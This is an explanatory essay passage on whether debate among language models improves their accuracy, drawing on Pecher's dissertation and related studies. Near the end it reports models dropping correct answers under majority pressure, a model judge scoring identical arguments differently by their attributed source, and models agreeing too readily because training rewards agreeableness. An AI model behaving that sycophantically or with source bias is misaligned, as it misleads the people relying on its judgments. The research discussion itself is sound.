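If debate helps because flawed reasoners catch each other's mistakes, it might also help reasoners that didn't evolve, such as language models. Pecher (2026) tested this in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath. Four models of very different sizes, from three companies, answered 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Each model then criticised the other three models' answers, read the criticisms of its own answer and could revise it. They repeated this for four rounds.

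The models' scores rose and moved closer together. Pecher then tested which parts of the procedure were responsible. When the models received irrelevant comments instead of real criticism, the larger ones hardly changed and the smaller ones got worse. When each model revised its answers alone, scores stayed nearly flat. When all four participants were copies of the same model, debate did not improve scores, whether the model was small or very large, and the smaller models' scores fell slightly.

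These results resemble what Mercier predicts for people who think alone or already agree. Pecher also read the transcripts for ten questions. By the dissertation's figures, models were right about 90 percent of the time after valid criticism and 53 percent of the time after invalid criticism. But easy questions tend to produce both valid criticism and right answers, so the criticism may not have caused the difference.

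A mixed group also contains stronger and weaker models, and the weaker ones could improve just by copying the stronger ones. In another experiment, a small model that began with 51 percent of its answers right reached 77 percent after five rounds of criticism from eight others, several of them much larger. A bigger model from the same family rose only from 72 to 73 percent. Perhaps the small model was better at recognising good arguments, or perhaps it changed its answers more readily when criticised, and its critics were usually right. Claidière and colleagues separated these explanations in people by telling some of them the answer without any reasons, and the same test would be easy to run on language models.

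Pecher concludes that argumentative reasoning probably works for reasoners in general and is not just a quirk of human evolution. Three repetitions of each experiment, with no significance tests, are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Even if it is true, it adds little support to Mercier and Sperber's account of where reasoning came from. If machines that never evolved to argue do better when they argue, then groups of people might also do better when they argue, whatever reasoning evolved for. The models also learned from enormous amounts of human writing, including arguments, so they are hardly an independent case.

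Debate doesn't reliably make language models more accurate. In Pecher's experiments, a mixed group of small models became less accurate over successive rounds, while groups of medium-sized and large models mostly improved. Majorities that agreed on a wrong answer sometimes persuaded a model to abandon a correct one. The models made little progress on questions that relied only on memory, such as the exact words the Queen says to her mirror in *Snow White*, because none of them could prove its version to the others.

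Pecher cites a similar problem in 2025 work by Liu and colleagues on detecting fake news, where debate could amplify an error if most of the models started with a strong bias towards it. An argument's source can also sway model judges. Loi had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rate a national-security argument on a scale from 0 to 1. The same text scored 0.36 when attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK and 0.64 when attributed to College Republicans. A source can be useful evidence about a claim that nobody can check, but it doesn't change how well an argument's reasons support its conclusion.

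Yao and colleagues found in 2025 that models often agree too soon because their training rewards them for being agreeable. The long-run formula shows how much this can hurt accuracy. If a question has two possible answers, and a model switches its answer half the time when another model objects, whoever is right, then *a* and *b* are both 50 percent. After one round of objections, the model will be right half the time, even if it answered every question correctly beforehand.
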